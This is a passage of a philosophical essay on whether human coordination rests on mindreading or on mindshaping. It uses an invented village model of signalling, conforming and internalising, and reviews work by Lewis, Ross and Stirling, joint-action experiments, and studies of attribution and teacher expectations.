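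The two positions differ most clearly in what they predict for an interpreter among people whose upbringing has nothing in common with hers. If the primacy thesis is right, she should be able to follow their simple goals but barely able to work out their beliefs. If Peters is right, she should understand them less well than she understands people at home, but well enough to begin correcting her mistakes, and she should improve as she and her hosts adjust to one another.

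## How could making oneself readable produce agreement about goals?

Signalling, conforming and internalising can all make a person easier to interpret, and a small model helps distinguish them. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates how agreement could arise but is not evidence of how people behave.

In a village where the library and the railway station stand close together, a man leaves his house, and a neighbour at her window wonders where he is going.

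### Signalling

To begin with there are two possible goals, A (the library) and B (the station), and the neighbour thinks them equally likely. The main road leads to both and costs 1 unit of effort either way. There is also a lane to each building. A lane costs 1.5 for someone who wants the building it leads to and 4 for someone who wants the other, because he has to double back. Walkers usually take cheap routes, but not always: the probability of a route is proportional to exp(−cost), which is the choice rule of inverse planning with β set at 1. The neighbour knows all this and applies Bayes' rule. For a man who wants the library, the figures are:

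| Route and its cost | exp(−cost) | Chance he takes it | Probability she then gives the library | Weight if he signals | Chance if he signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, 1 | 0.368 | 0.604 | 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| Library lane, 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.366 | 0.924 | 0.191 | 0.674 |
| Station lane, 4 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

The entries under exp(−cost) add up to 0.609, and dividing each by that total gives the chance that he takes the route. If the neighbour sees him in the library lane, she compares the 0.366 of library-goers who use it with the 0.030 of station-goers who do, and gives the library 0.366 / 0.396, or about 0.92. The main road tells her nothing. On average, the probability she gives to his true goal is

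0.604 × 0.5 + 0.366 × 0.924 + 0.030 × 0.076 ≈ 0.64

and by symmetry it is the same for a man who wants the station.

Now suppose that he also cares about being understood. To the (negative) cost of each route he adds 2 times the natural logarithm of the probability that she will then give to his true goal. Psychologists have modelled people who demonstrate a task to a learner in much this way. The main road, which leaves her at even odds, now costs him 1 + 1.39 = 2.39, while the library lane costs only 1.5 + 0.16 = 1.66, so the lane has become the better choice. Equivalently, each weight is multiplied by the square of her probability, which gives the last two columns. He now takes the lane about two times in three, and her average rises to

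0.325 × 0.5 + 0.674 × 0.924 ≈ 0.79

She reasons exactly as before, and the whole gain comes from his choice of route. His average effort rises only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.34.

Two neighbours who make the same assumptions would assign the same probability to the library being the man's goal even without signalling. Signalling makes their agreement more definite and more often right. If each had to name one goal, and tossed their own coin after seeing the man on the main road, they would name the same goal 70 per cent of the time without signalling and 84 per cent with it.

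### Conforming and internalising

Suppose there is also a goal C, strolling about with no destination. Nobody in the village recognises this as something a person might be doing, so when a man tries it, people stop him, offer directions and ask what he has lost. These interruptions reduce the value of strolling by 2. One villager values strolling at 3, the library at 2 and the station at 0. If we leave aside any drawbacks of the routes and assume that he takes the best option, he goes to the library, because it is worth 2 to him and strolling is worth only 3 − 2 = 1. The neighbours all say that he wants to go to the library, and they correctly predict that he will go there tomorrow, but he would stroll if people didn't interrupt him.

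The neighbours reason correctly, but strolling is not on their list of goals, and he gives them no reason to add it. He may even take the library lane to avoid questions, which will make them more confident that he wants to go to the library. He does intend to go there, so they are right in a thin sense, but they are wrong if they mean that this is what he would most like to do.

Suppose he goes every week until he has favourite authors and a favourite chair, and the library comes to be worth 3.5 to him. He now prefers it to strolling even when strolling carries no penalty, so what the neighbours have been saying all along has become true. They could not have noticed the change, because he was already going to the library when it was worth, say, 2.5 to him and they were wrong.

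The rise from 2 to 3.5 is an assumption. Habit alone might produce it, but the neighbours' description could also contribute. In a June 2026 symposium abstract, Fernández Castro argues that ascribing a mental state or an identity to someone both justifies their past behaviour and prescribes their future behaviour, since a person who is X should act in certain ways from now on. A man everyone calls a reader may therefore feel that he ought to read.

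So the neighbours' agreement reveals a goal the man already had if he is signalling, and hides one if he is conforming. If he has internalised the goal, the practice behind their agreement created it.

### Taking the audience away

Suppose the neighbours all go on holiday, and the man knows it. If he was signalling, he still goes to the library but takes the main road again most of the time. If he has internalised the goal, he also still goes to the library. If he was conforming, he goes for a stroll instead. Removing the audience therefore separates conforming from the other two, provided one looks at his destination and not his route, since the signaller's route changes too.

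The test cannot separate signalling from internalising, because by then both men want the library. Their histories differ, so one would also need to know what each did in private before the visits began.

It can also fail to detect conformity. A man may keep visiting the library out of habit, or feel foolish strolling even when nobody is looking. An unrecognised goal can also have disadvantages that don't depend on being watched. If C were a card game that nobody else in the village knew, he might go to the library although he would much rather play cards, and sending the neighbours away would not give him anyone to play with.

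### Lewis on convention

In the village, the lanes are informative because of where they lead. Suppose instead that both lanes serve both buildings and cost 1.5 for everyone. Every route then leaves the neighbour at even odds, so the man's wish to be understood makes no difference. But suppose that, for whatever reason, the neighbours come to treat the left-hand lane as a 92 per cent sign of the library and the right-hand lane as an equally good sign of the station. A library-goer who cares about being understood will then take the left-hand lane 67 per cent of the time and the right-hand lane less than once in two hundred. His behaviour more than bears out their expectation. Walkers would have borne out the opposite expectation just as well.

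In *Convention* (1969), Lewis calls this kind of situation a coordination problem. When a telephone call is cut off, for example, one person needs to ring back and the other to wait, and in an example he takes from David Hume, two rowers need to keep the same rhythm. Neither person much minds who rings back or which rhythm they keep. The parties' interests mostly coincide, and at least two combinations of actions are equilibria, meaning that nobody could have done better by acting differently alone. In Lewis's strict version, each party would have done worse by acting differently alone, and nobody would have gained if any one of the others had done so.

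Lewis thinks people usually solve coordination problems through matching expectations, with each person doing his part because he expects the others to do theirs. A convention is a regularity that keeps solving such a problem. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), later work keeps the idea of an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem and focuses on how groups arrive at one. It puts less weight on Lewis's further requirement of common knowledge, which means that everybody knows the relevant facts, knows that everybody knows them, and so on. *Conventions*, which argues for a looser definition, objects that this requirement would make it almost impossible for a large society to establish a new convention.

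An arbitrary convention can still create facts. Once the village has settled on the left-hand lane, taking it indicates that someone is going to the library. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), claims about property and the value of money can be true although both rest largely on convention.

Lewis also points out that an equilibrium need not be the best outcome for anybody. Suppose all the villagers are secretly like the man who would rather stroll. Everyone goes to the library and gets 2. If everyone strolled, nobody would ask questions and each would get 3, but anyone who strolls alone gets 1. If *p* is the probability that the others will accept strolling, then strolling is worth 3 − 2(1 − *p*) to a villager, which exceeds 2 only when *p* is more than one half. Once he values the library at 2.5, *p* must exceed three quarters, and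 at 3 even certainty is not enough. Internalising the convention therefore makes it harder to leave, and once he values the library at more than 3, he has no reason to leave it.

Ross, Stirling and Tummolini (2024), in *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games*, discuss the same sequence as "Kuran cases", after Timur Kuran. In these cases, a norm survives even though most or even all people no longer prefer it, because something, such as fear of shame or of the secret police, keeps them from revealing what they want. If the norm lasts, people's preferences may shift to fit it. They may then no longer be worse off by their own standards, even though they are no richer than before.

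### Does Lewis's account meet the holism problem?

Lewis explains how people can form matching expectations by replicating one another's reasoning. If I know your preferences and your beliefs about the relevant facts, and know that you are reasonably rational, I can work through your reasoning and predict what you will do. But you are reasoning partly about what I will do, so I may have to replicate your replication of my reasoning, and so on. The village example, with its original lanes, shows how this starts. A neighbour who realises that the man is choosing his route with her in mind should become almost certain when she sees him in the library lane, and her average rises again, to 0.84. He could then adjust to her new way of reading him.

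In his 2026 keynote abstract, Zawidzki argues that Lewis's analysis fails to account for coordination because of holism. This objection is strongest against Lewis's assumption that I already know your beliefs, preferences and degree of rationality, because behaviour underdetermines all three. The neighbour in the village also knows them from the start. If she had to learn them by watching people walk, she would infer the wrong preferences in a village of secret strollers.

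Cognition and Culture's *Communication without Metapsychology*, a criticism of Thom Scott-Phillips's book *Speaking Our Minds*, proposes a way round the problem. Interpreters can often ask what anybody in a person's position ought to know or do, without considering that person's mental states. They agree because they grew up with similar expectations. Someone solving a crossword knows nothing about its setter's psychology, but can find the answer from spelling, puns and shared general knowledge. The essay adds that if we understood speakers by inferring their mental states, friends should be easier to understand than strangers, since we know more about them. Yet talking to a stranger who speaks the same language seems just as effortless. This is an impression, not a measurement, and it fits simple exchanges, such as asking for directions, better than conversations about personal matters,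 such as a divorce.

A defender of Lewis could reply that his account does not require certainty. An agent needs only enough confidence to make doing his part worthwhile, which is more than 0.5 for some of Lewis's payoffs and more than 0.9 for others. An interpreter can be that confident without ruling out every rival set of beliefs and desires, as the raised-hand case showed. People also do not always replicate one another's reasoning. *Mindreading for Cooperation*, a doctoral dissertation, notes that they often coordinate by repeating choices that worked before.

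Repetition helps only if both parties agree on what counts as doing the same thing again. Suppose the man took the left-hand lane last Tuesday, in the rain, to return a book. The neighbour might conclude that taking the lane means he is going to the library, or that he uses it in wet weather. Shared training is a good candidate for what leads them both to the same generalisation, though a common human psychology may also contribute. Zawidzki's complaint is therefore better understood as a question about where matching expectations come from than as a refutation of Lewis's account of what a convention is. *David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, describes Lewis's conventions as resting on people's knowledge and experience of one another's flexible behaviour. Zawidzki would say that shaping first has to make the behaviour less flexible.

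Relying on norms can also hide what people prefer. A neighbour who predicts where a man in the library lane is going by asking where he ought to go will be right if he conforms, but won't learn that he would rather stroll. As Ross and colleagues report, Zawidzki thinks mindreading is necessary when someone seems to be concealing beliefs or preferences, or when one party understands such states much better than the other, as with a parent and child. But a successful conformer doesn't seem to be concealing anything, so nobody has a reason to try mindreading.

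### Preferences that depend on one another

Lewis's players have fixed preferences, and the villager's preference for the library changed only by assumption. *Mindshaping and strategic learning* (2025) identifies two obstacles to modelling such changes. Standard game theory requires preferences to be fixed before play begins, and standard games on networks allow influence in only one direction. The philosopher and economist Don Ross and the engineer Wynn Stirling avoid both obstacles with conditional game theory, which was first developed for controlling groups of robots. In *Economics, social neuroscience, and mindshaping* (2020), they call mindreading "at best a derivative and special basis for social coordination". Game theorists usually represent mindreading as inferring what other players want. In *Mindshaping, conditional games, and the Harsanyi Doctrine* (2025), Ross and Stirling contrast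 this with people settling their preferences jointly.

In a conditional game, a player who is not yet sure what she prefers specifies what she would prefer given what others prefer. These conditional preferences are scaled to add up to 1, so they can be combined like conditional probabilities. Multiplying them gives a joint function for the group, and summing over the other players gives each person's resulting preferences. The game can then be solved by ordinary methods.

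Here is an example of mutual influence between two people, again with invented numbers. If Ben were wholly in favour of the library, Ann would give it a weight of 0.9 and strolling 0.1. If he were wholly in favour of strolling, she would give the library 0.4. Ben would give the library 0.8 if Ann were wholly in favour of it and 0.3 if she were wholly in favour of strolling. If Ann starts out wholly in favour of strolling, Ben gives the library 0.3, which moves Ann to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.55. The next round takes her to 0.69, and she settles at about 0.73, with Ben at 0.67. If she starts out wholly in favour of the library, she moves to 0.80, then 0.75, and settles at the same 0.73.

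Ross and colleagues use a theorem about Markov chains (processes in which each state depends only on the one before) to show that this convergence is general, provided that enough influence flows between the players. If Ann and Ben merely copied each other, the condition would fail and Ann's preferences would stay where they began. When the condition holds, even a perfect reading of Ann's settled preferences would not reveal what she first wanted. This is a pure form of internalising, and it happens to both people at once.

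The method still involves mindreading, however. What Ann and Ben end up wanting depends on how each responds to the other, and those responses are fixed in advance, as preferences are in a standard game. Each responds to a conjecture about what the other prefers, so some rudimentary mindreading already occurs during the shaping. Peters's view that mindreading and mindshaping depend on each other fits the method at least as well as the primacy thesis does.

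Ross and colleagues also simulated a game in which four players each put $50, $25 or nothing into a common fund, and every dollar contributed returns 50 cents to each of them. The norm is to give $25. In the comparison group, players follow the norm only if the previous round's average matched it and all four are sensitive enough to norms, so a single indifferent player causes everyone to abandon it. The other group plays the same game, but its players sometimes influence one another, which can raise or lower their sensitivity to the norm. Over 100 runs of 50 rounds, one setting of the influence raised the count of norm-following from 126 to 4,653, while another raised it only from 105 to 147. The comparison group's count varied between 105 and 194 even though the settings did not affect it, so the smaller difference could easily be chance.

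Ross and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept, not an empirical theory. It shows that influence can sustain a norm if it is strong enough, but the modellers chose how strong to make it. *Mindshaping and strategic learning* suggests that the mathematics could be used to design laboratory experiments that detect and measure mindshaping. Such an experiment would need to include private choices, because a player who has come to care about the norm and one who fears the others' disapproval will both put in $25 while the others are watching.

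## Do people act so as to be understood?

The villager who takes the library lane so that his neighbour will understand him is invented, but psychologists have looked for the same behaviour in real people. Most of them study joint action, in which two people have to coordinate their movements, as when they carry a table or push-start a car. An experimenter can control what each partner sees and knows, and then measure whether either moves differently because of it.

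### Keeping regular time

Suppose two people have to press a key at the same moment, and neither can tell when the other is about to press. Each can make their timing easier to predict by pressing after about the same interval every time. Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011), in *Making oneself predictable*, tested whether people do this. Pairs sat side by side, and a signal told each person which of two keys to press. In two experiments they tried to respond together, and in a third they tried to respond in close succession. In all three, people's timing varied less than when they did the task alone, and the less it varied, the better the pair coordinated.

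People might become steadier merely because somebody is sitting next to them. As a check, *Making oneself predictable* included pairs who did independent tasks side by side. Among these pairs, steadier timing did not go with closer coordination, so the link between the two depends on an intention to coordinate. This does not quite show that people steady themselves only when they have a partner to coordinate with.

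*Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability* (Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, 2013) used a longer action to examine when people rely on this strategy. Twenty-four students worked in pairs. Each steered a cursor from a spaceship to a planet, avoiding an asteroid belt, and tried to arrive at the same time as their partner. In one condition, cardboard hid the partner and the partner's screen, while in the other both were visible. A tone sounded at each arrival, so even with the cardboard in place they learned how far apart in time they had arrived.

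With the partner hidden, people moved faster and their timing varied less. Based on the published statistics, the difference was about 0.76 standard deviations for speed and 0.47 for variability, where the standard deviation measures how much the difference varied from person to person. These are moderate effects, and the one for variability only just reached significance. The researchers had expected pairs who could see each other to arrive closer together, but the two conditions did not differ.

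Behind the cardboard, people with less variable timing were better coordinated even after allowing for speed, whereas speed made no difference after allowing for variability. People probably hurried because it made their timing more regular. The researchers also matched each person's trials at random with other trials by the same partner. If two people coordinate by watching each other, this should make their coordination look much worse, because each movement was a response to a particular movement by the partner. If each person is simply being regular, it should have less effect. Reshuffling made coordination look worse in both conditions, but significantly more so when the partners had been able to see each other.

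The strategy seems to be widespread. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* cites half a dozen studies in which people reduced their variability in other joint tasks. The strategy also requires very little knowledge of the other person. Vesper and colleagues suggest that someone using it may represent only her own part, the fact that somebody will do the rest, and the result they both want. This fits Zawidzki's view, since people coordinate by restricting their own actions, with almost no mindreading.

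But a steady partner reveals when she will act, whereas the thesis is about agreement on what people are trying to do. Both partners already knew the goal because the experimenter had told them. A person can be predictable without being interpretable. If a man leaves his house at 8.15 every morning, his neighbour can predict when he will leave but may have no idea where he is going.

### Exaggerating a movement

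Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013), in *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, studied pairs in which one person had a goal that the other needed to discover. Two strangers sat facing each other, each with a bottle-shaped object that was thin at the top and thick at the bottom. Through headphones, one of them heard a tone that meant "top" or "bottom". The other heard only the word "same" or "opposite", so had to work out from the first person's movement where to grasp. They had to touch their objects at the same time, could not talk, and earned money according to how often they succeeded as a pair. Nobody told them that one was leading and the other following. The 14 participants worked in seven pairs and took turns in the two roles.

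When leading, people raised their hands higher on the way to the top and kept them lower on the way to the bottom than they did when following. They closed finger and thumb more tightly and more consistently for the thin part. They also reached peak speed earlier, which left more of the movement for the partner to interpret. These differences were between 1.1 and 1.8 standard deviations, by the same measure as before. These effects are very large, but estimates from 14 people are rough, and the two members of a pair do not provide independent evidence because each affects the other.

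Comparing leaders with followers also makes the leaders' exaggeration hard to measure. A follower starts without knowing the target, and may sensibly aim for the middle until she can tell where to go. Her movements would then be less extreme and more variable than a leader's, even if leaders did nothing for her benefit. Followers did take longer to start. Comparing leaders with people who know the target but have nobody to inform would show how much of the difference is due to the leaders' exaggeration.

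Followers also tended to copy the leader. When they had to grasp the bottom while the leader reached for the top, they raised their hands higher than they needed to, and the more this happened, the worse the pair's timing was (a correlation of −0.29). Zawidzki thinks imitation is one of the main ways people become alike, but here it hindered coordination because the task called for different actions.

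Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, offer a formal theory of such exaggeration. The signaller faces the same trade-off as the villager choosing his route, but she is choosing the path of her hand. The theory starts with the range of movements that a person would naturally make for a given goal, then discards more of those that a rival goal would also make likely. The remaining movements still reach the goal but are easier to tell apart from movements towards the alternatives. The further they depart from the natural range, the more effortful and awkward they are. The signaller weighs that against the observer's improved chance of recognising the goal.

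Two of the three tests by Pezzulo and colleagues used artificial data. With two possible reaches, to the left and to the right, the signalling movement differed most from the natural one near the start, where the two paths overlapped, and returned to it towards the end. A simulated observer recognised the goal sooner from the signalling movement than from the natural one. The third test used the recordings of Sacheli and colleagues. Without signalling, the model reproduced the leaders' movements poorly. With signalling, the error fell almost to zero, and the fit was best when the amount of signalling changed during the reach. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Pezzulo and colleagues estimated that amount from the recordings and, as they acknowledge, have no explicit account of what determines it.

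Better evidence that people exaggerate for the observer's sake comes from experiments in which the observer's knowledge changes. Pezzulo and colleagues report that in one of their earlier experiments, the partner who knew the joint goal altered her actions until the other became more certain. Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015) found that leaders adjusted their signalling to their past interactions with a partner, and that signalling improved the pair's later performance.

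Exaggeration requires more knowledge of the other person than regular timing does. In the artificial data, a reach to the left had to deviate further, and for longer, when the alternative was a reach to the centre than when it was a reach to the right. So to exaggerate usefully, a person must have some idea of what else the observer thinks she might be doing. Peters would expect this, since he holds that shaping and reading depend on each other. Zawidzki could answer that exaggeration takes only a grasp of which goals are possible, which is much less than attributing beliefs in the full sense.

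The same skill can also be used to mislead. A footballer who feints exaggerates the signs of a goal he does not have, and his opponent misreads him because she is good at reading movements. Sacheli and colleagues paid both partners for succeeding together, so their participants had no reason to be hard to read. Their results show that people can make themselves easier to read when they benefit from it, but do not show how often people prefer not to.

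### Showing and doing

People sometimes act mainly to be understood, as when they demonstrate a task. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) built a Bayesian model of a teacher who chooses actions based on what a learner will infer from them. In two experiments, people teaching a task acted systematically differently from people simply doing it, in the ways the model predicted.

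When Will, the cabinetmaker, planes a board for a customer, he takes the strokes that finish the job soonest, but when he shows his son Ron how to plane, he may go slowly, lift the tool well clear of the wood on the way back, and pause where the grain changes direction, even though none of this improves the board. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain in later work that a demonstration builds on an ordinary act that keeps its ordinary purpose, and that it works because actor and observer both understand that the actor also means to convey something. This shared understanding gives the pauses, repetitions and exaggerations their meaning.

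An observer who doesn't consider that people may want to be understood would make predictable mistakes. If Ron thinks his father only wants a smooth board, he will use inverse planning to explain the pause as part of the technique or as tiredness. If he also considers that his father may want to be understood, he can explain it as a way of drawing his attention to the grain. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that an observer could even detect the intention to communicate by noticing that a movement is not the one that would best serve its practical goal.

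People make similar adjustments outside these experiments. Pezzulo and colleagues cite research showing that mothers exaggerate their vowels and movements for infants, and that people often articulate more clearly when there is noise. Teaching matters particularly to the mindshaping thesis, because it is one of Zawidzki's main forms of shaping. But when Will teaches Ron by demonstration, Will makes his actions easier to interpret without changing his own goal, and Ron's mind changes. The thesis requires both to happen to the same person, who becomes easier to interpret *because* his mind has changed.

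### Excuses and corrections

The pairs in the bottle and spaceship experiments were not allowed to talk. Outside the laboratory, people who find each other puzzling usually say something about it, and McGeer bases much of her case on what they say.

McGeer argues that when people misjudge the mind of someone in their own community, they generally don't respond by looking for a better hypothesis, as they would with a squirrel. They first ask the person for an explanation or an excuse, and if it is inadequate, they ask the person to conform to accepted norms in future. For example, they might ask someone who clings to a belief against all the evidence "how could you believe that?", and later refuse to continue the conversation until he puts his biases aside. The person criticised can dispute the norm, or argue that the critic broke it. McGeer counts knowing how to apologise, explain and negotiate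 as part of being a competent folk psychologist, and concludes that people chiefly want to remain comprehensible to one another.

Zawidzki relies on the same habit of criticism. Peters replies that criticism fits a joint function equally well, and that reply is hard to reject here too. Similarly, a railway company disciplines drivers who run late partly to keep its timetable accurate, but the timetable is still for finding out when trains leave.

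The first of McGeer's two stages, the request for an excuse, is itself a way of finding out about a mind. Suppose a colleague who said that the meeting was on Tuesday fails to appear, and explains that she thought it had moved to Wednesday. Her listeners learn from her excuse that she had a belief they did not know about. They continue to think that she wanted to attend, but revise their view of when she thought the meeting was, as good mindreaders should. Only the second stage, the demand that she check the calendar in future, is clearly an attempt to shape her.

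The argument also applies less well to goals than to beliefs. If the neighbour thinks that a man is walking to the library and he turns off towards the station, she changes her mind. She does not expect an apology unless he had told her that he was going to the library or had promised to return her book. People demand excuses when someone has made a commitment, holds a role, or has used a recognised gesture, like the customer who raised his hand. Much everyday agreement about goals concerns people to whom none of this applies, and in those cases interpreters behave much as the standard view predicts.

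McGeer appeals to ordinary experience, which is good evidence that corrections happen but poor evidence of how often. An experimenter could show people someone acting against an earlier attribution and count how many revise it, ask for a reason or criticise. That would test her claim about frequency, but it would not decide between her and Peters, who also expects criticism. Having participants bet on what the person will do next would help. Suppose they see a man who praises paying taxes and evades his own. If they still say that he believes in paying taxes but bet that he will evade them again, they are using the attribution to hold him to a standard and no longer to predict what he will do. If what they say about him changes along with their bets, they are using the attribution for prediction, as in ordinary mindreading, though they may also use it for other purposes.

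### From a few seconds to a lifetime

In these experiments, people usually made some effort to be predictable or understood, but the experimenter set their goals. A leader who heard the tone for "top" had no private wish to grasp the bottom, so the experiments could not have detected conformity, and nobody came to want anything new. The experiments show signalling, over a few seconds at a time, between partners who want the same result.

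Steady timing comes closest to what Zawidzki describes. People made their own behaviour less varied to suit a partner, and he thinks they do something similar with their beliefs and preferences throughout their lives. But giving up a trade, a faith or an unusual way of spending one's evenings is a much greater sacrifice than giving up variation in when one presses a key, so people's readiness to steady their timing is weak evidence that they would make these larger changes.

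A direct test would have to follow people as they join a practice, such as apprentices or army recruits, and compare them with similar people who did not join. People who choose to join probably resemble the members already, so the best case would be an institution that allocates its places by lottery. Before the lottery, and repeatedly over several years afterwards, researchers would use applicants' private choices to record what they want, including some goals that the practice recognises and some that it does not. At each stage, they would also ask members who had never met the newcomers to predict what the newcomers will do, because members who knew them might predict better over time simply from getting to know them as individuals.

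If the newcomers do become easier for strangers to predict, their private choices would help to show why:

| What the newcomers have done | Private choices after some years |
|---|---|
| Signalled: learned to display the goals they already had | Much as before they joined, and in line with what they do in public |
| Conformed: acted out the goals that the practice recognises | Much as before they joined, and at odds with what they do in public |
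| Internalised: come to want what the practice recognises | Changed, and now in line with what they do in public |

Real people would presumably show a mixture, and the mindshaping thesis depends most on the proportions. It requires a good deal of internalising, because in the other two rows the newcomers' wants remain as varied as before.

Even this study would cover only one practice, which people joined as adults. Zawidzki's claim is about shaping that begins at birth, so there are no earlier private choices to compare with later ones. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar people with different upbringings, such as siblings raised in different communities. They would also have to separate the effect of upbringing on the siblings' goals from its effect on how they show those goals.

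## Do attributions change the people they describe?

Following apprentices or recruits for years would be slow and expensive. Psychologists have more often told people something about themselves, or told someone else something about them, and then checked whether it came true. Unlike the experiments on joint action, these studies can detect changes in people. But most concern tidiness, arithmetic and school marks, and only a few concern what people want.

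### How an attribution can make itself true

One way an attribution can change the person it describes is by changing how the interpreter treats them. In an example from Peters, Tom wrongly believes that Jane is angry with him and becomes hostile, and his hostility makes her angry. Jane need not know what Tom believed, because she is reacting to how he treats her. She would react the same way if he were hostile because of a headache.

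Attributions can also change people who want to meet others' expectations. Jack, a devout Christian, is wrongly convinced that his young daughter Sue believes in God. He expects her to read the Bible and is pleased when she does. Sue notices this and wants to please him, so she acts as if she believes, and after some time she does. Unlike Jane, Sue has to work out what someone thinks of her. Like Ron with cabinetmaking, she first conforms and later internalises.

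People can also describe themselves and then try to live up to the description. *First-person Folk Psychology* (De Bruin 2016) compares two accounts of this. According to the philosopher Richard Moran, someone who says what he believes normally does so by considering whether the thing is true and making up his mind, not by looking inside himself and reporting what he finds. His statement has a special authority because the matter is up to him. On McGeer's account, he must also make sure that he sticks to what he has decided.

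Suppose a man sincerely says he wants to stop smoking but is still smoking a couple of months later. He reviews his reasons and finds them as good as ever. More deliberation will not help, but he can ask his friends not to give him cigarettes, and he can stay indoors when they go out to smoke. Moran thinks that someone who manages himself this way is treating his own mind as if it were another person's. De Bruin, following McGeer, thinks the man's decision already committed him to regulating himself however he needs to. To do that, he has to observe himself and notice, for instance, that he smokes when stressed. So even here, shaping depends on some reading of a mind, in this case his own.

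The routes often combine. If Ron had told his friends he was going to be a cabinetmaker, he would have had that claim to live up to as well as his father's hopes. But if he had never noticed what his father thought of him, only the tools and lessons could have affected him.

### Telling children that they are tidy

In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975), Miller, Brickman and Bolen compared telling children what they are like with telling them what they should be like. In the first of two studies, they tried to teach fifth graders, about ten years old, not to litter and to clean up after others. One group heard repeatedly that they were neat and tidy people, another that they should be neat and tidy, and a control group heard neither message.

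Telling children that they were tidy worked considerably better than telling them that they should be. According to Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the data, the measure was how much the children used the wastebasket. Peters adds that littering fell sharply and stayed down among the children told they were tidy, while among those told they should be tidy it fell moderately and then returned to the control group's level.

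The second study examined second graders' mathematics achievement and self-esteem. Some children heard repeatedly that they had the ability to do well in mathematics, and others that they had the motivation. Both groups improved more than children who received comparable persuasion or no treatment. So did children whom the researchers rewarded for solving problems.

Miller and colleagues suggest that persuasion works less well because it contains an unflattering attribution. Telling a child that she should be tidy implies that she isn't, while telling her that she is tidy hides the attempt to change her.

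It is less clear what changed in the children. A child who uses the wastebasket may have internalised the goal of a clean classroom, or she may be conforming to keep the good opinion that adults seem to have of her. The effect still appeared in tests several weeks after the initial ones, but the children were presumably still at school with people who had heard them described as tidy. Whether they littered in a park where nobody knew them would have been better evidence of what they wanted. Improvement in arithmetic is harder to fake, but it could come from greater confidence without any change in goals.

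Later researchers tested subtler attributions that differed by only a word or two. Bryan, Master and Walton (2014) asked children between three and six either to help or to "be a helper", and the second group helped more. Foster-Hanson and colleagues (2020) found that this wording can backfire. When four- and five-year-olds ran into difficulty while trying to help, those asked to be helpers became more negative about helping and gave up more readily. A likely reason is that failing as a helper seems to count against the person and not just the attempt.

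The evidence from adults is mixed. Bryan, Walton and colleagues reported in 2011 that asking people survey questions about "being a voter" instead of about voting raised turnout. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) tested the wording in a larger field experiment and found no effect. The original researchers objected that the later elections were too minor for being a voter to mean much. If they are right, a description changes people's behavior only when they already care about fitting it, so it strengthens an existing goal rather than creating a new one.

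### What teachers expect

Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson carried out the best-known experiment on expectations in the 1960s. They told primary-school teachers that certain pupils were about to make unusual progress, though they had picked the pupils at random. By the end of the school year, these pupils had gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates, mainly in the youngest classes. The attribution could have affected the children without their hearing it, through the way their teachers treated them.

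Psychologists have since disagreed about how large such effects are. Lee Jussim, whose work on stereotypes Peters uses against the primacy thesis, summarises his 2012 book in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015). He concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies are real and occasionally powerful, but on average tend to be "weak, fragile, and fleeting". His evidence includes several failed attempts to replicate the classic studies, and meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) that consistently found small or at best moderate effects.

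In the book's chapter *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim collects every quantitative study he knew of that measured naturally occurring self-fulfilling prophecies in classrooms. The effects range from 0 to 0.4, where 1 would mean that expectations completely determined results, and most fall between 0.1 and 0.2. The simple average is 0.17, which falls to 0.07 when the studies are weighted by number of pupils.

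Suppose a teacher expects half of her pupils to pass a test and the other half to fail, and half of the class passes. If the effect of her expectations is 0.17 and works like a correlation, about 58 per cent of the pupils she expected to pass will do so, against 42 per cent of the rest. If the effect is 0.07, the figures are roughly 53 and 47 per cent.

The lower average is probably nearer the truth. Larger studies found smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.71 between sample size and effect size. Jussim attributes this to publication bias. Results vary more in small samples, and a small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, without which a journal is unlikely to publish it. So the published small studies are disproportionately those that happened to find large effects. But imprecise measurement of expectations or achievement weakens the observed correlations,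 so the figures may slightly understate the effect.

Other reviews have found very different average effects, partly because they included different kinds of experiments. Rosenthal and Rubin's 1978 review of 345 experiments on interpersonal expectations found an average of 0.70 standard deviations. Raudenbush's 1984 review, which covered only the effect of teachers' expectations on pupils' intelligence scores, found 0.11. When effects are small, figures in standard deviations are about twice as large as correlations.

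*Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), by Jussim and Kent Harber, suggests that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' achievement more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. A teacher who expects a child to do well in mathematics has usually seen the child do well in it before.

A small effect might still matter if it built up. If a teacher's low opinion sets a pupil back a little in one year, the next teacher may see a slightly weaker pupil, form a lower opinion and set the pupil back a little more, until the gap is large. Jussim, in *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, finds this argument compelling but thinks there is an equally good one for the opposite conclusion, so only data can decide. Four studies had followed pupils over time, including Rosenthal and Jacobson's own. None found that the effects accumulated,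 and all found some evidence that they faded.

Several people may also expect the same thing of someone at once. Jussim thinks the effects of these expectations add up to some extent, but that the usual classroom studies already include this, since their figures cover the expectations of a pupil's different teachers over the same period. Outside the classroom, he found only a handful of studies, with inconsistent results. He later wrote in *Why Accuracy Dominates Bias and Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that little had changed since his book, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

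The main exception is pupils stigmatized for their race, class or record of low achievement, among whom researchers have found unusually large effects. It is unclear whether the expectations mostly help or harm these pupils. Jussim's own research found that some of the largest effects were helpful, while several other studies found more evidence of harm.

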